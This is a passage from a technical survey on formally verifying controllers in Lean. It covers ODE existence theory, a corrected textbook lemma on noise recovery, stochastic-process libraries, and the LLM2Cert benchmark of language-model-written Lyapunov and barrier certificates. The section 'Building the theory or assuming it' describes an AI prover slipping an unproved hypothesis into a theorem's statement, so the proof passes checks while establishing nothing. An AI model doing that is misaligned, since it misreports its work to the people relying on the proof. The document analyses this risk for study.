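The local theorem applies at every state the solution reaches. In the ball of radius x around a state x > 0, states are at most 2x, so the speed is at most 4x², and the theorem guarantees a solution for a further time x/(4x²) = 1/(4x). At time t this equals (1 − t)/4, a quarter of the time remaining until t = 1. We can apply the theorem again from each new state, but each application covers only a quarter of the remaining time, so the solution gets arbitrarily close to t = 1 without reaching it in any finite number of applications.

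A careless statement in Lean can hide the problem:

```lean
theorem false_alarm : ∃ x : ℝ → ℝ,
    x 0 = 1 ∧ ∀ t, deriv x t = x t ^ 2 := by sorry
```

This appears to state that a solution exists for all time, and it can be proved with the earlier example, x(t) = 1/(1 − t). The solution breaks down only at t = 1, where Lean's conventions for division by zero and for missing derivatives make both sides of the equation zero. The formula also satisfies the equation for t > 1, on a separate branch that comes up from minus infinity. Mathlib's own definition of a solution rules out this proof because it uses `HasDerivAt`, which requires the derivative to exist.

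The standard way to exclude such escapes is often called the escape lemma, which the University of Toronto's *Tutorial 7A* sets as an exercise. If a solution cannot continue past some finite time, its distance from the origin must tend to infinity as that time approaches. The hint is that from any state within distance R of the origin, the solution can continue for a time τ that depends only on R. A solution that kept returning to within R just before its supposed end could therefore always continue past it. In a more general version, a solution that cannot continue past a finite time eventually leaves every compact set.

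With this lemma, a Lyapunov function also proves that solutions exist for all future time. Suppose that V never increases along solutions while they exist, and that the states with V ≤ V(x₀) form a compact set. The solution from x₀ stays in that set, so by the escape lemma it never ends. For x' = −x³, the set is the interval from −R to R, where R = |x₀|. Within distance R of any state in this interval, the speed is at most 8R³, so each application of the local theorem extends the solution by a time of at least 1/(8R²). This bound is the same at every step, whereas for x' = x² the steps shrink.

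Once the escape lemma is in the library, an engineer who has found a suitable V would need to prove only the inequalities for V and the compactness of one set. The first two parts of the controller proof would follow from general theorems, leaving mostly the third part, where competition-style skill is useful.

### Isabelle and other Lean libraries

The proof assistant Isabelle has had much of this theory for years. Immler's *Ordinary Differential Equations* (2026) describes its library, which has proofs of local and global existence and proofs that the flow depends continuously, and under suitable conditions differentiably, on the starting state. In the Archive of Formal Proofs, *Theory Picard_Lindeloef_Qualitative* defines the maximal existence interval, the longest stretch of time on which a solution exists. *Theory Flow*, also in the Archive, includes a lemma that uses a solution's confinement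 to a compact set to show that a given time lies in this interval, the kind of result a Lyapunov argument needs.

| Result | Mathlib and submitted additions, mid-2026 | Isabelle |
|---|---|---|
| Local existence and uniqueness | yes | yes |
| Global existence | only on compact spaces or with a uniform time step | yes |
| Flow differentiable in the starting state | in progress | yes |
| Poincaré–Bendixson theorem | no | yes |
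| Rigorous numerical bounds on solutions | no | yes |
| Solutions on general curved spaces | yes | no |

The Poincaré–Bendixson theorem concerns bounded trajectories in the plane. If such a trajectory does not come arbitrarily close to an equilibrium, it approaches a repeating loop. Nobody had solved the Lean version as of June, according to lean-eval's *Poincaré–Bendixson theorem*, although Immler and Tan had already proved the theorem in Isabelle.

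The numerical tools are perhaps more useful for controllers. They compute regions that provably contain the solution, even when it has no known formula, so they can show that a machine avoids an unsafe region over a given period. Yin and Kudryashov left out computation and aimed for generality. Their theorems cover infinite-dimensional spaces, while the earlier work in Isabelle concentrated on n-dimensional ones. This generality brings little immediate benefit for most controllers, which have only a few state variables.

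Doll and Shames nevertheless chose Lean, mainly because Mathlib is a single library with one set of definitions, whereas Isabelle and Rocq users often have to combine separate developments. Yin and Kudryashov note that Immler and Tan described combining independently built libraries as a major difficulty. Another advantage of Lean over some specialised tools is that its kernel checks every proof step, whereas KeYmaera X, a prover for hybrid systems, relies on outside programs such as Mathematica and SMT solvers for some steps.

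Mejari and colleagues name two other collections of control proofs in Lean that appeared in 2026: LeanForControl, by Gokhale and Bullo, and *Control Theory in Lean*, by Forgione, who is also a coauthor of their paper. They add that control engineers do not yet use proof assistants widely. The three new libraries may each end up defining stability differently, and the TaoBench results suggest that a prover familiar with one set of definitions could do worse with another. None of the libraries is likely to make up much of any model's training data yet.

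### Building the theory or assuming it

An AI prover that needs a theorem missing from Mathlib can either prove it first or, much more easily, add it to the assumptions. A stability theorem might assume that a flow Φ exists for all time and satisfies the equation, and its proof would then follow the sublevel-set argument. The file contains no `sorry` and Lean's list of axioms looks normal, because the gap is now part of the theorem's statement. This hypothesis is true for x' = −x³, and someone can prove it later, but it is false for x' = x², so a theorem that assumes it establishes nothing about that system. A reader can tell the two cases apart only by working out whether solutions exist for all time, which the proof skipped.

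The definition of `Stable` given earlier for x' = −x³ has a milder form of the same weakness, because it covers only trajectories that exist for all future time. If there were none, the system would count as stable. Doll and Shames avoid this by using a flow, but they then have to construct one.

Constructing a solution can take fairly little work for a single system. If the solution has a formula, that is enough. *Nonlinear dynamical systems & control theory*, the documentation for Doll and Shames's library, does this for the one-dimensional contraction with flow x₀·exp(−rt). Without a formula, a prover can still use Mathlib's local theorem with a standard trick. Take x' = −x³ again, starting between −R and R, and replace the right-hand side by g(x) = −c(x)³, where c(x) equals x between −R and R and the nearer endpoint outside. The size of g is then at most R³ everywhere, and the size of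 its slope is at most 3R². Both bounds hold in balls of every size, so we can choose the radius a = R³T, and the local theorem gives a solution up to any time T.

The value of x² never increases along that solution, because x and g(x) have opposite signs. The state therefore stays between −R and R, where g(x) = −x³, so the solution also solves the original equation. Mathlib's uniqueness theorem shows that solutions on longer and longer time intervals agree where they overlap, so they combine into one solution for all future time.

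This argument suggests that "not possible" is too strong for particular systems, although Doll and Shames are right that Mathlib had no general theorem to cite. The argument needs perhaps half a dozen helper lemmas, none of them deep. The general escape lemma is also undergraduate material, and current agentic systems could probably formalize it. GPT-6 Astra wrote supporting theory of this kind on AutoformBench. Axiom Prover leads lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* with 264 problems solved, including theorems about dynamical systems that need theory missing from Mathlib.

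A competition-trained prover that writes one proof at a time is in a much weaker position. Competition problems almost never require proving a new general theorem first, so training on them gives little practice in noticing that one is missing. Such a prover would probably get stuck or cite a global existence theorem that Mathlib lacks, the kind of error provers made on other benchmarks. Adding the escape lemma to Mathlib would help it more than a better score on PutnamBench, because for many controllers the lemma would reduce proving that solutions exist to proving inequalities and checking compactness.

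## Random noise: a system identification lemma and probability in Lean

The systems in those stability theorems follow their equations exactly. Wind, friction and sensor errors affect real machines unpredictably, and engineers usually model these effects as random noise. Engineers also estimate a machine's model from noisy measurements, which is called system identification. This task is relevant to the fourth part of a controller proof, the match between model and machine.

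The November 2026 paper by Mejari and colleagues is, as far as they know, the first work on system identification in a proof assistant. Its main example is a lemma from Lennart Ljung's textbook *System Identification* (1999). They wrote the Lean code with help from Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and personally reviewed the statements. The work revealed a gap in the textbook's proof and showed that the lemma as printed is slightly too strong.

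### Recovering noise from its effects

Suppose that a disturbance v is a weighted sum of present and past noise:

v(t) = h(0)e(t) + h(1)e(t − 1) + h(2)e(t − 2) + …

The values e(t) are white noise, meaning independent random numbers with mean zero and the same variance. The weights h form a filter H(q), where q⁻¹ is a delay of one step. For example, H(q) = 1 − ½q⁻¹ means v(t) = e(t) − ½e(t − 1). The best forecast of v(t) from the past is then −½e(t − 1). But the engineer measures only v, so must work out e(t − 1) from earlier values of v.

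Ljung's Lemma 3.1 gives a formula for this. It assumes that the absolute values of the weights have a finite sum and that 1/H(z) is analytic for |z| ≥ 1. Then 1/H(z) has a series in powers of z⁻¹ with weights g(0), g(1), …, and the lemma's conclusion is that e(t) = Σ g(k)v(t − k). In the example, 1/(1 − ½z⁻¹) = 1 + ½z⁻¹ + ¼z⁻² + …, so e(t) should equal v(t) + ½v(t − 1) + ¼v(t − 2) + ….

The proof starts from the fact that H times 1/H is 1. Comparing powers of z shows that the sum of g(k)h(ℓ − k) over k from 0 to ℓ is 1 for ℓ = 0 and 0 for every other ℓ. Substituting the definition of v then gives

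Σₖ g(k)v(t − k) = Σₖ Σₛ g(k)h(s)e(t − k − s) = Σ_ℓ (Σₖ g(k)h(ℓ − k)) e(t − ℓ) = e(t)

The middle equality reorders an infinite double sum. The left side adds the terms for each k separately, while the right side groups them by ℓ = k + s, the age of the noise. Unlike with a finite sum, reordering an infinite sum can change its value.

Mejari and colleagues give a counterexample with the filter above and e(t) = 2⁻ᵗ, a sequence that doubles with each step into the past. Here v(t) = 2⁻ᵗ − ½ · 2⁻⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ = 0 at every time, so the formula returns zero, although e(0) = 1. At t = 0, every k contributes one term equal to 1 and one equal to −1. The two groupings are

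(1 − 1) + (1 − 1) + … = 0 and 1 + (−1 + 1) + (−1 + 1) + … = 1

No other formula could do better, because noise that is always zero also gives v = 0.

### Finding the correct statement

For this filter, the first n + 1 terms of the formula collapse to

v(t) + ½v(t − 1) + … + 2⁻ⁿv(t − n) = e(t) − 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾e(t − n − 1)

The formula is therefore correct exactly when the last term tends to zero. If the noise never exceeds some bound M, the last term is at most M/2ⁿ⁺¹, so the formula holds for every possible noise sequence.

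Normally distributed noise has no such bound. But if the mean of |e(t)| is at most C at all times, then the mean of Σ 2⁻ⁿ|e(t − n)| is at most 2C. Since this sum is nonnegative and has a finite mean, with probability one it converges, its terms tend to zero, and the formula holds.

Mejari and colleagues use the same argument for general filters. The mean of the whole double sum, with absolute values, is at most the largest mean of |e| times Σ|g(k)| times Σ|h(s)|. When that sum is finite, Fubini's theorem allows the reordering. White noise with variance λ has a mean absolute value of at most √λ, so Ljung's own assumptions about the noise are enough for the weaker conclusion. For the example filter, the repaired claim could look like this in Lean:

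```lean
theorem recover {Ω : Type*} [MeasurableSpace Ω] (μ : Measure Ω)
    (e v : ℤ → Ω → ℝ) (C : ℝ)
    (int : ∀ t, Integrable (e t) μ)
    (bound : ∀ t, ∫ ω, |e t ω| ∂μ ≤ C)
    (model : ∀ t ω, v t ω = e t ω - e (t - 1) ω / 2) :
    ∀ᵐ ω ∂μ, ∀ t,
      e t ω = ∑' k : ℕ, (1 / 2 : ℝ) ^ k * v (t - k) ω := by sorry
```

Each `ω` is one possible history of the noise, and `∀ᵐ` means "for all histories outside a set of probability zero". The theorem is false without the line `int`, because Lean defines an integral that does not exist as zero, so noise with an infinite mean would satisfy `bound`.

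The correction is small in practice, because white noise produces a sequence like the counterexample with probability zero and many readers would already assume "with probability one". Lean only rejected the proof until someone justified the reordering; it did not find the counterexample.

Competition problems come with correct English statements, but the published statement of this lemma was too strong, so an AI prover given the literal version would fail however many attempts it had. Someone also had to choose between two correct versions. One assumes bounded noise and its conclusion holds for every history, while the other assumes finite variance and its conclusion holds with probability one. The choice depends on what the engineer needs, and no benchmark score measures the ability to make it. Once the statement is right, the rest is standard measure theory that Mathlib covers.

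Another theorem in the paper is closer to competition work. In an ARX model, the predicted output is a weighted sum of past outputs and inputs. The theorem is that two sets of weights must be equal if they give the same prediction for all signals. The proof, about eight lines in Lean, uses signals that are 1 at a single time and 0 otherwise, each of which isolates one weight. It does not show that the signals an engineer recorded are enough to determine the weights.

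### What a noisy controller proof needs

A discrete-time loop updates x to ax + w, where |a| ≤ 1 and w is fresh noise with mean zero and variance σ². If V(x) = x², the conditional expectation of the next V, which is its average given everything up to now, is a²x² + σ². V can therefore rise on average near the target, but by at most σ² per step.

Over N steps, V plus σ² for each remaining step never rises on average. A process with this property is a supermartingale, and a martingale is one that on average neither rises nor falls. A standard inequality for nonnegative supermartingales then gives

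P(V reaches c within N steps) ≤ (V(x₀) + Nσ²)/c

If the system starts at zero with σ = 0.1, the chance that |x| reaches 10 within 100 steps is at most 1%. Tools for verifying random systems are designed to provide guarantees of this kind. The *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025), from an annual competition of such tools, includes a benchmark of a water network with random consumption.

The four parts of a controller proof reappear here. The inequality to check is a²x² + σ² ≤ x² + σ², and the certificate theorem is the bound on the probability. Proving existence now requires constructing a probability measure on infinitely long trajectories. The model matches the machine only if the real disturbances have the assumed mean, variance and independence.

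| Tool | Use in the proof | Mathlib itself, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional expectation | the average next V, given the past | yes |
| Martingales | from average decrease to a probability bound | in discrete time, with convergence theorems and a maximal inequality |
| Markov processes | random trajectories whose next step depends only on the present | transition kernels and the measure on infinite trajectories |
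| Stochastic differential equations | noise in continuous time | no Itô integral; Brownian motion defined without continuous paths |

Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, already has most of the general probability theory for a discrete-time system like the one above. The work behind *A formalization of Doob's martingale convergence theorems in mathlib* (2023) included conditional expectation, stopping times and martingales. In 2025, Etienne Marion added the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, which gives the measure on infinite trajectories. Even so, people often say that Lean has little probability theory. In April 2025, Zihao Zhang wrote on the Lean forum, in *Is there a library for Probability Theory?*, that Mathlib did not seem to cover the subject, and another user replied that it did.

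Mathlib's definitions are often more general than a textbook's, which adds some work. *From Lecture Notes to Lean* (2026) describes a project to formalize a probability textbook, which must prove that the book's definition of the integral agrees with Mathlib's before it can use Mathlib's theorem on limits of integrals. A prover given textbook definitions would have to do the same, and on TaoBench such differences in definitions lowered scores considerably.

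### A Lyapunov argument for learning algorithms

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, proved in Lean that two of its oldest algorithms, Q-learning and linear temporal-difference learning, converge with probability one. Q-learning keeps an estimate of the long-run reward of each action in each state. After each step, it moves one estimate part of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Both algorithms have the form

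next w = w + α(f(w) − w) + noise

where w holds the estimates, α is a step size that shrinks over time, and the correct answer w\* satisfies f(w\*) = w\*. The proof uses a Lyapunov function φ of the error w − w\*, and the main condition is

E[next φ | past] ≤ (1 − T)φ + C·T²

Here T is proportional to the step size. By a special case of the Robbins–Siegmund theorem, φ tends to zero with probability one if the values of T sum to infinity and their squares have a finite sum. The infinite sum gives enough total correction to remove any initial error, and the finite sum of squares limits the accumulated noise.

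Checking the condition for Q-learning takes an unusual φ, half the square of the p-norm (Σ|xᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p). The error then shrinks at a rate proportional to 1 − γn^(1/p), where n is the number of state–action pairs and γ < 1 measures how much f contracts errors. For n = 100 and γ = 0.9, the ordinary distance (p = 2) gives −8, which doesn't show that the error shrinks. The smallest whole number p that gives a positive rate is 44. This step resembles a competition problem because, with the right φ, everything follows from an elementary inequality.

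Much more of the effort went into a formula that takes one line on paper. If a process with finitely many states is now in state y, the expected value of a quantity G after n steps is Σ Pⁿ(y, y')G(y'), where P is the matrix of transition probabilities. The Lean proof took about 1,000 lines, a tenth of the project. Mathlib defines conditional expectation abstractly, through its averages over events, and only up to sets of probability zero. The Ionescu-Tulcea construction also allows each step to depend on the whole history, so Zhang had to simplify it for processes that depend only on the present.

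The theorems cover finitely many states and actions, a fixed rule for choosing actions, and step sizes 1/(t + 2)^ν with ν between 2/3 and 1. The usual proofs compare the algorithm with a differential equation and allow a wider range of step sizes, but Zhang avoided this method because Mathlib's theory of differential equations has gaps.

One reason for doing this in Lean is that published proofs in the field have contained serious errors. Zhang cites a peer-reviewed paper with a main result that is wrong, according to its erratum, another that gave only a "pseudoproof" of what became the main result of a different paper in 2021, and a textbook whose second edition fixes a major gap in the first. People found all three problems without a proof assistant, so the examples show a need for formal proofs but don't show that formal proofs have caught such errors.

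### Brownian motion and stochastic differential equations

In continuous time, the usual model of noise is Brownian motion, a random continuous path B whose change between times s and t is normally distributed with mean zero and variance t − s. *Formalization of Brownian motion in Lean* (Degenne, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2025) constructs it by first building a process with the right distribution at any finite set of times. This alone does not guarantee continuous paths. Continuity matters for safety because "the state never leaves the safe set" is a claim about uncountably many times.

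The Kolmogorov–Chentsov theorem closes this gap. If the mean of |X(t) − X(s)|ᵖ is at most M|t − s|^q for some constants p > 0, q > 1 and M, then there is a process with continuous paths that agrees with X at each time with probability one. For Brownian motion, the mean of the fourth power is 3(t − s)², so p = 4 and q = 2 satisfy the condition. The project's written plan for the proof had a small gap and some wrong constants, which contributors fixed as they formalized the proof.

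Controllers also need stochastic differential equations, such as

dX = b dt + σ dB

where b is the ordinary motion and σ the strength of the noise. To give the last term a meaning, one needs the Itô integral. A second phase of the Brownian motion project aims to put it and Itô's formula into Mathlib for a broad class of noise that includes jumps. The project's slides *Stochastic integrals in Lean* (2026) list one of the main prerequisites as "basically not started" in January.

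*A Formally Verified Library of Mathematical Finance in Lean 4*, by the independent researcher Coelho (2026), constructs the Itô integral for Brownian motion alone and proves Itô's formula. For dX = b dt + σ dB, the formula gives V(X) a drift of V'b + ½V''σ². Adding noise to the earlier loop gives dX = −X³ dt + σ dB, and with V(x) = x² the drift is −2x⁴ + σ². For σ = 0.1 this is negative only when |x| is above about 0.27, so the certificate shows a pull towards a region around the target rather than to the target itself.

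The library does not yet provide everything needed for that conclusion. Its existence theorem requires b and σ to be Lipschitz, and −x³ is not. For a Lipschitz system, the theorem gives a unique solution over any period, but the solution is an element of an abstract space that treats processes as the same if they differ only on a negligible set. Itô's formula needs continuous paths, so an engineer would still have to prove that the solution has a continuous version. The library also lacks the general Itô formula for two state variables, although its product rule covers quadratic functions of position and velocity when there is a single source of noise.

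Coelho's proof of Girsanov's theorem has a similar restriction. The theorem shows how to reweight the probabilities of trajectories so that noise with an added drift θ becomes ordinary Brownian motion. If θ is constant, the weight over a period T is exp(−θB(T) − θ²T/2), whose mean is 1. In Coelho's proof the drift can vary randomly but must be bounded, and the drift in a control problem, such as −x³, is often unbounded.

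Of the 804 results that Coelho lists, 766 have full proofs, 18 restate theorems from Mathlib or the Brownian motion project, and 20 prove less than their names suggest. Eleven of the 20, including five theorems on Markov chains, assume the textbook's conclusion. Zhang had already proved one of these five, the uniqueness of the long-run distribution, for a class of finite chains. Work outside Mathlib is spread over separate libraries, and a prover that uses only one of them may assume a result already proved in another.

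Coelho also reports an error that Lean's checks could not detect. An earlier version of the library had a theorem that option prices in a model with n time steps approach the Black–Scholes price as n grows. The theorem assumed that the model allows no riskless profit for every n, including n = 0. When n = 0, the length of a step is T/0, which Lean sets to zero, so the condition fails. No market satisfied the assumption, so the theorem was vacuous, although the paper had reported it as checked end to end. Coelho found the error by reading the statement, restricted the assumption to n ≥ 1, and proved that the new condition holds for suitable interest rates and volatilities.

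The claim that Lean has little probability theory is therefore wrong for measure theory and discrete-time martingales, but still fair for much of continuous-time probability and the long-run behaviour of Markov processes. StochBench, a benchmark from September 2026, shows how these gaps affect AI evaluation. Of its 450 graduate problems on random processes, 336 take the properties they need as assumptions, according to Coelho, because the Itô integral and other foundations were missing. A high score on those problems would show little about whether a prover could build the foundations.

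### How much of this AI did

AI's share of the work grew over the period. *Second phase of the project* (Degenne, 2025) describes three weeks of planning followed by three weeks in which volunteers wrote the Lean proofs. Degenne used Copilot, a code-completion tool, to draft the formal statements of many of the lemmas, then corrected them. Zhang began with no knowledge of Lean and finished in three months of part-time work, using Gemini and ChatGPT to learn, to search Mathlib and to prove small lemmas. In November 2025 Zhang judged that language models could not have done the project alone, mainly because they could not reliably turn informal theorems into formal statements or design a framework.

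Coelho used Claude Code throughout. In June 2026, *A Machine-Checked Itô Calculus for Brownian Motion* first described Coelho's development of the Itô integral, which then had about 7,200 lines and lacked Itô's formula for functions without growth limits. By November the library included that formula and totaled about 158,000 lines, a sixth of them ported from another contributor's work. AI probably explains much of this speed, but no one has measured how much. An automated pipeline drafted and proved only four of the 804 entries from start to finish, and Coelho revised each by hand.

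These accounts name only general tools, so they provide no evidence that competition-trained provers can do this work. People also kept control of the statements in every project. Models have become much better at proofs since Zhang's assessment, but the errors in Ljung's lemma and the option-pricing theorem were both in the statements.

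## Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates written by a language model: LLM2Cert

In the work on random noise, people chose the statements and AI helped with the proofs. A controller proof also needs a certificate, and finding one can be harder than checking it. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model for both. The system proposes a Lyapunov function or a barrier certificate, and a controller if the plant needs one. It then tries to prove every inequality the certificate requires, some with SMT solvers and others with Lean. The model is GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model with no special training in control.

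LLM2Cert verified certificates for 81 of 105 systems. This October 2026 result is the most direct evidence so far on the third part of a controller proof, the inequalities, although most of them were never checked in Lean.

### BarrierBench and inconclusive solvers

This work's predecessor, *BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025), used only solvers. It tested general-purpose models on finding barrier certificates for 100 systems, 68 of which also needed a controller. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 41 from a single prompt, and 90 when it could also see a similar problem with its solution and revise its answer after a failure. GPT-4o's total rose from 17 to 46.

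Some of these systems are very easy to certify. In one discrete-time example, the state (x₁, x₂) moves to (−x₂/100, x₁/100), so every step shrinks the distance from the origin a hundredfold. Any circle centered at the origin that separates the starting states from the unsafe ones gives a certificate. In several others, the controller can act on every state variable without limit, so it can cancel the plant's motion.

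Taheri and colleagues tested each proposal on 5,000 sampled states and then passed it to SMT solvers, which search for a counterexample, a state that violates the condition. "Unsat" means that no such state exists, so the condition holds, while "sat" comes with a counterexample. Algorithms can settle any such question about polynomials, given enough time, but none can do so for every formula with sines or cosines.

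The solver dReal handles these functions by allowing a small error δ. *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) defines such a solver as one that reports either that the formula has no solution or that a version loosened by δ has one. The second result, "δ-sat", is inconclusive. For example, to check V(x) = x² for the loop x' = −x³, the solver searches for an x ≠ 0 with −2x⁴ ≥ 0. No such x exists, but with δ = 0.001 the loosened condition is −2x⁴ ≥ −0.001, which holds for every x within about 0.15 of zero. So dReal can return δ-sat for a valid Lyapunov function.

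Researchers often avoid this problem by leaving out a small region around the target. For the system x' = −x − x³, one earlier verification covered only the states with 0.1 ≤ |x| ≤ 1, so it doesn't show that x settles at zero. Taheri and colleagues sometimes replaced sines and cosines with Taylor polynomials, which changes the system. For example, 1 + cos x is never negative, but its approximation 2 − x²/2 is negative when |x| > 2.

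### The 105 systems of DynaCertBench

Cao and colleagues built DynaCertBench, a benchmark in which every certificate must satisfy the exact conditions. They collected 233 entries from BarrierBench and 15 papers and kept 80 distinct systems. They dropped 68 of BarrierBench's 100 entries, most of them because the controller cancelled the difficult terms or the extra state variables added nothing.

Only seven of the 80 had five or more state variables. Cao and colleagues therefore added 11 variants of existing systems, some with limits on the controller's inputs, and 14 new systems, each with between five and ten state variables. The benchmark has four kinds of task:

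| Task | What the certificate must show | Systems | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | trajectories near the target stay near it and, in most tasks, converge to it | 26 | 21 |
| Region of attraction | every trajectory from a given set converges to the target | 12 | 8 |
| Invariant set | trajectories never leave some set that contains no unsafe state | 13 | 7 |
| Safety | no trajectory from the starting states reaches an unsafe state | 54 | 45 |

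### From a proposal to a proof

The procedure has five steps:

1. GPT-5.6 Sol receives the equations, the sets of states and any limits on the inputs. It returns a formula for the certificate and, where needed, one for the controller.
2. Ordinary software turns the certificate into a list of proof obligations and tests them on sampled states. If one fails, the model receives the offending states and tries again.
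3. A router sends each obligation to the SMT solvers or directly to Lean. The solvers have 30 seconds. An unsat verdict settles the obligation, and a counterexample rejects the certificate.
4. Obligations that end in δ-sat or a timeout go to Lean. The model has up to six rounds and 15 minutes to prove each one, with Lean's error messages after every failure.
5. If an obligation is still open, the model receives the diagnostics and proposes a new certificate. It can make up to five proposals in 40 minutes.

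The software fixes the theorem statement and accepts only a proof body, so the model can't make an obligation easier. It also rejects any proof that contains `sorry` or uses an axiom beyond Lean's standard three. Cao and colleagues separately proved in Lean that the conditions for each task imply stability or safety, which covers the second part of a controller proof.

### A barrier certificate on the unit circle

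One of the safety problems has two state variables and two inputs:

x₁' = x₂ + u₀
x₂' = −(3/10)x₁ − (1/5)(1 + cos x₁)x₂ − (1/10)x₁³ + u₁

The system starts within 0.6 of the origin and must avoid the disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). Each input must stay between −1 and 1. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed

W = 1 − x₁² − x₂², u₀ = −x₁/(1 + x₁²), u₁ = −x₂/(1 + x₂²)

W is positive inside the unit circle and negative outside it. (The barrier B(x) = x² − 1 in the first section had the opposite sign, positive on the unsafe states.) Three of the four obligations are easy:

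- The inputs respect their limits, because |x|/(1 + x²) is never more than 1/2.
- W is at least 1 − 0.36 = 0.64 on the starting states.
- W is negative on the unsafe disc, because the disc's nearest point is 2√2 − 1 ≈ 1.83 from the origin.

The solver cvc5 proved the first of these, and Z3 proved the other two.

The fourth obligation is that W increases along trajectories wherever W = 0, so that trajectories on the unit circle move inwards. By the chain rule, the Lie derivative of W is −2x₁x₁' − 2x₂x₂'. Substituting the equations and the controller gives

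2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²) + q·x₁x₂ + (2/5)(1 + cos x₁)x₂², where q = −7/5 + x₁²/5

No solver settled the sign of this expression. Z3 and Yices do not support cosines. dReal does, but it needs bounds on the variables, and this problem covers the whole plane. cvc5 ran out of time. The obligation therefore went to Lean, where it amounts to this, with a and b for x₁ and x₂:

```lean
theorem inward (a b : ℝ) (circle : a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 = 1) :
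    0 < 2 * a ^ 2 / (1 + a ^ 2) + 2 * b ^ 2 / (1 + b ^ 2)
      + (a ^ 2 / 5 - 7 / 5) * (a * b)
      + 2 / 5 * (1 + Real.cos a) * b ^ 2 := by sorry
```

The model's proof bounds each term separately. On the circle, x₁² is at most 1, so 1 + x₁² is at most 2 and the first term is at least x₁². Similarly, the second term is at least x₂², so the first two terms sum to at least x₁² + x₂² = 1. The product x₁x₂ lies between −1/2 and 1/2, and q lies between −7/5 and −6/5, so the third term is at least −7/10. The last term is never negative. The Lie derivative is therefore at least 1 − 7/10 = 3/10.

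This is a competition-style inequality. It no longer involves the differential equation, and its proof needs only one fact about the cosine, that it is never below −1. The tactic `nlinarith`, which also finished the two-line example in the first section, combines the bounds to complete the proof. GPT-5.6 Sol needed three attempts. The first left out part of a theorem's name and the second applied a theorem in the wrong form. The model corrected both mistakes with the help of Lean's messages.

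A better query might have made Lean unnecessary here. The condition W = 0 already keeps both variables between −1 and 1, which are the bounds dReal lacked. If the query stated these bounds, dReal should be able to return unsat, because the margin of 3/10 is far larger than its tolerance of 0.001. Some of the solvers' failures in this study may therefore come from how the software wrote the queries.

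### The division of labour between solvers and Lean

| Configuration | From the literature (80) | Variants (11) | New (14) | All 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One proposal, no feedback | 54 | 4 | 5 | 63 |
| SMT only, with feedback | 53 | 3 | 1 | 57 |
| Lean only, with feedback | 57 | 2 | 1 | 60 |
| SMT and Lean, with feedback | 66 | 7 | 8 | 81 |

For the first configuration, Cao and colleagues counted the successful runs that had needed no feedback instead of running it separately. Those runs could presumably use both the solvers and Lean, which would explain how one proposal can beat either tool with feedback. Combining the tools helped most on the new systems, where eight were verified, compared with one for either tool alone.

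The full version of LLM2Cert also did better than five older methods, most of which train a neural network as the certificate. Those methods support 51 of the 105 systems. Together they verified 19 by their own standards, but only 11 of these passed a check of the exact conditions. LLM2Cert verified 40 of the 51, but missed two that an older method had verified.

To compare the solvers with Lean directly, Cao and colleagues took the 81 successful certificates and proved their obligations again with each tool alone. This time they allowed up to 15 minutes per obligation.

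| Tool | Polynomial systems (41) | Mean time | Non-polynomial systems (40) | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT only | 41 | 1.7 s | 18 | 8.3 s |
| Lean only | 30 | 512 s | 34 | 638 s |

On polynomial systems, the solvers verified every certificate that Lean did, plus 11 more, and were about 300 times faster. An engineer with a polynomial model therefore can't verify more certificates by using an AI prover, but does get the stronger guarantee of a Lean proof. On systems with functions such as sines and exponentials, however, Lean verified 21 certificates that the solvers could not. One certificate needed both tools, because neither could prove all of its obligations alone. Raising the solvers' time limit from 30 seconds to 15 minutes per obligation increased the number of certificates they verified only from 58 to 59.

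This comparison doesn't cover certificates that neither tool could verify, because all 81 came from successful runs of the combined system. If every obligation from these certificates goes to the solvers first, they settle 270 of the 296 within 30 seconds. Of the 26 that need Lean, 20 concern how the certificate changes along trajectories, like the fourth obligation above. Three others state that V grows without limit in every direction, which the system can't express as a solver query.

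Feedback from Lean helped a great deal, as it did on AutoformBench. Cao and colleagues took 26 obligations for which the first Lean proof had failed and had the model try again with different amounts of feedback. When told only that the proof had failed, the model repaired one. With Lean's raw error messages it repaired 17, and with sorted messages and matching theorems from Mathlib it repaired 21. Most of the gain came from seeing the error messages, and the four additional repairs could be partly chance.

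### The 24 unresolved systems

Most of the failures look like a shortage of time. In six of the 24 unresolved runs, the model produced no usable certificate before the deadline. The other 18 reached Lean, and Cao and colleagues recorded the last event in each:

| Last event | Systems |
|---|---|
| The model's call timed out or the overall deadline passed | 10 |
| The model returned a Lean proof in an invalid format | 3 |
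| A file of helper lemmas took too long to check | 2 |
| Lean's compiler timed out | 1 |
| The model provider's rate limit stopped the call | 1 |
| The model reported that it could not finish | 1 |

These events show where a run stopped, but not always why it failed. In three of the runs, for example, the certificate also violated another condition, so it could not have been proved valid in Lean.

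The token budget was small compared with those in other recent work. A successful run used about 15,000 recorded tokens on average, roughly a hundredth of what GPT-5.4 used per exercise as an agent on CAM-Bench. The true average is somewhat higher, because about three in ten calls returned no token count. Even so, a larger budget would probably resolve several of the 24.

At least one system has no certificate that meets the benchmark's conditions. Its equations are x₁' = x₂ and x₂' = x₁, its starting states have x₁ ≤ 0 and x₂ ≤ 0, and its unsafe states have x₁ > 0. The system is safe because both variables stay at or below zero. But W must be at least zero at the origin, which is a starting state, and negative at all unsafe states, some of which are arbitrarily close to the origin. By continuity, W is therefore zero at the origin. The conditions then require W to be increasing there, but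 the origin is an equilibrium, so W cannot change. Another system in the benchmark is known to have no polynomial Lyapunov function, though it may have one of another kind.

### What the 81 results depend on

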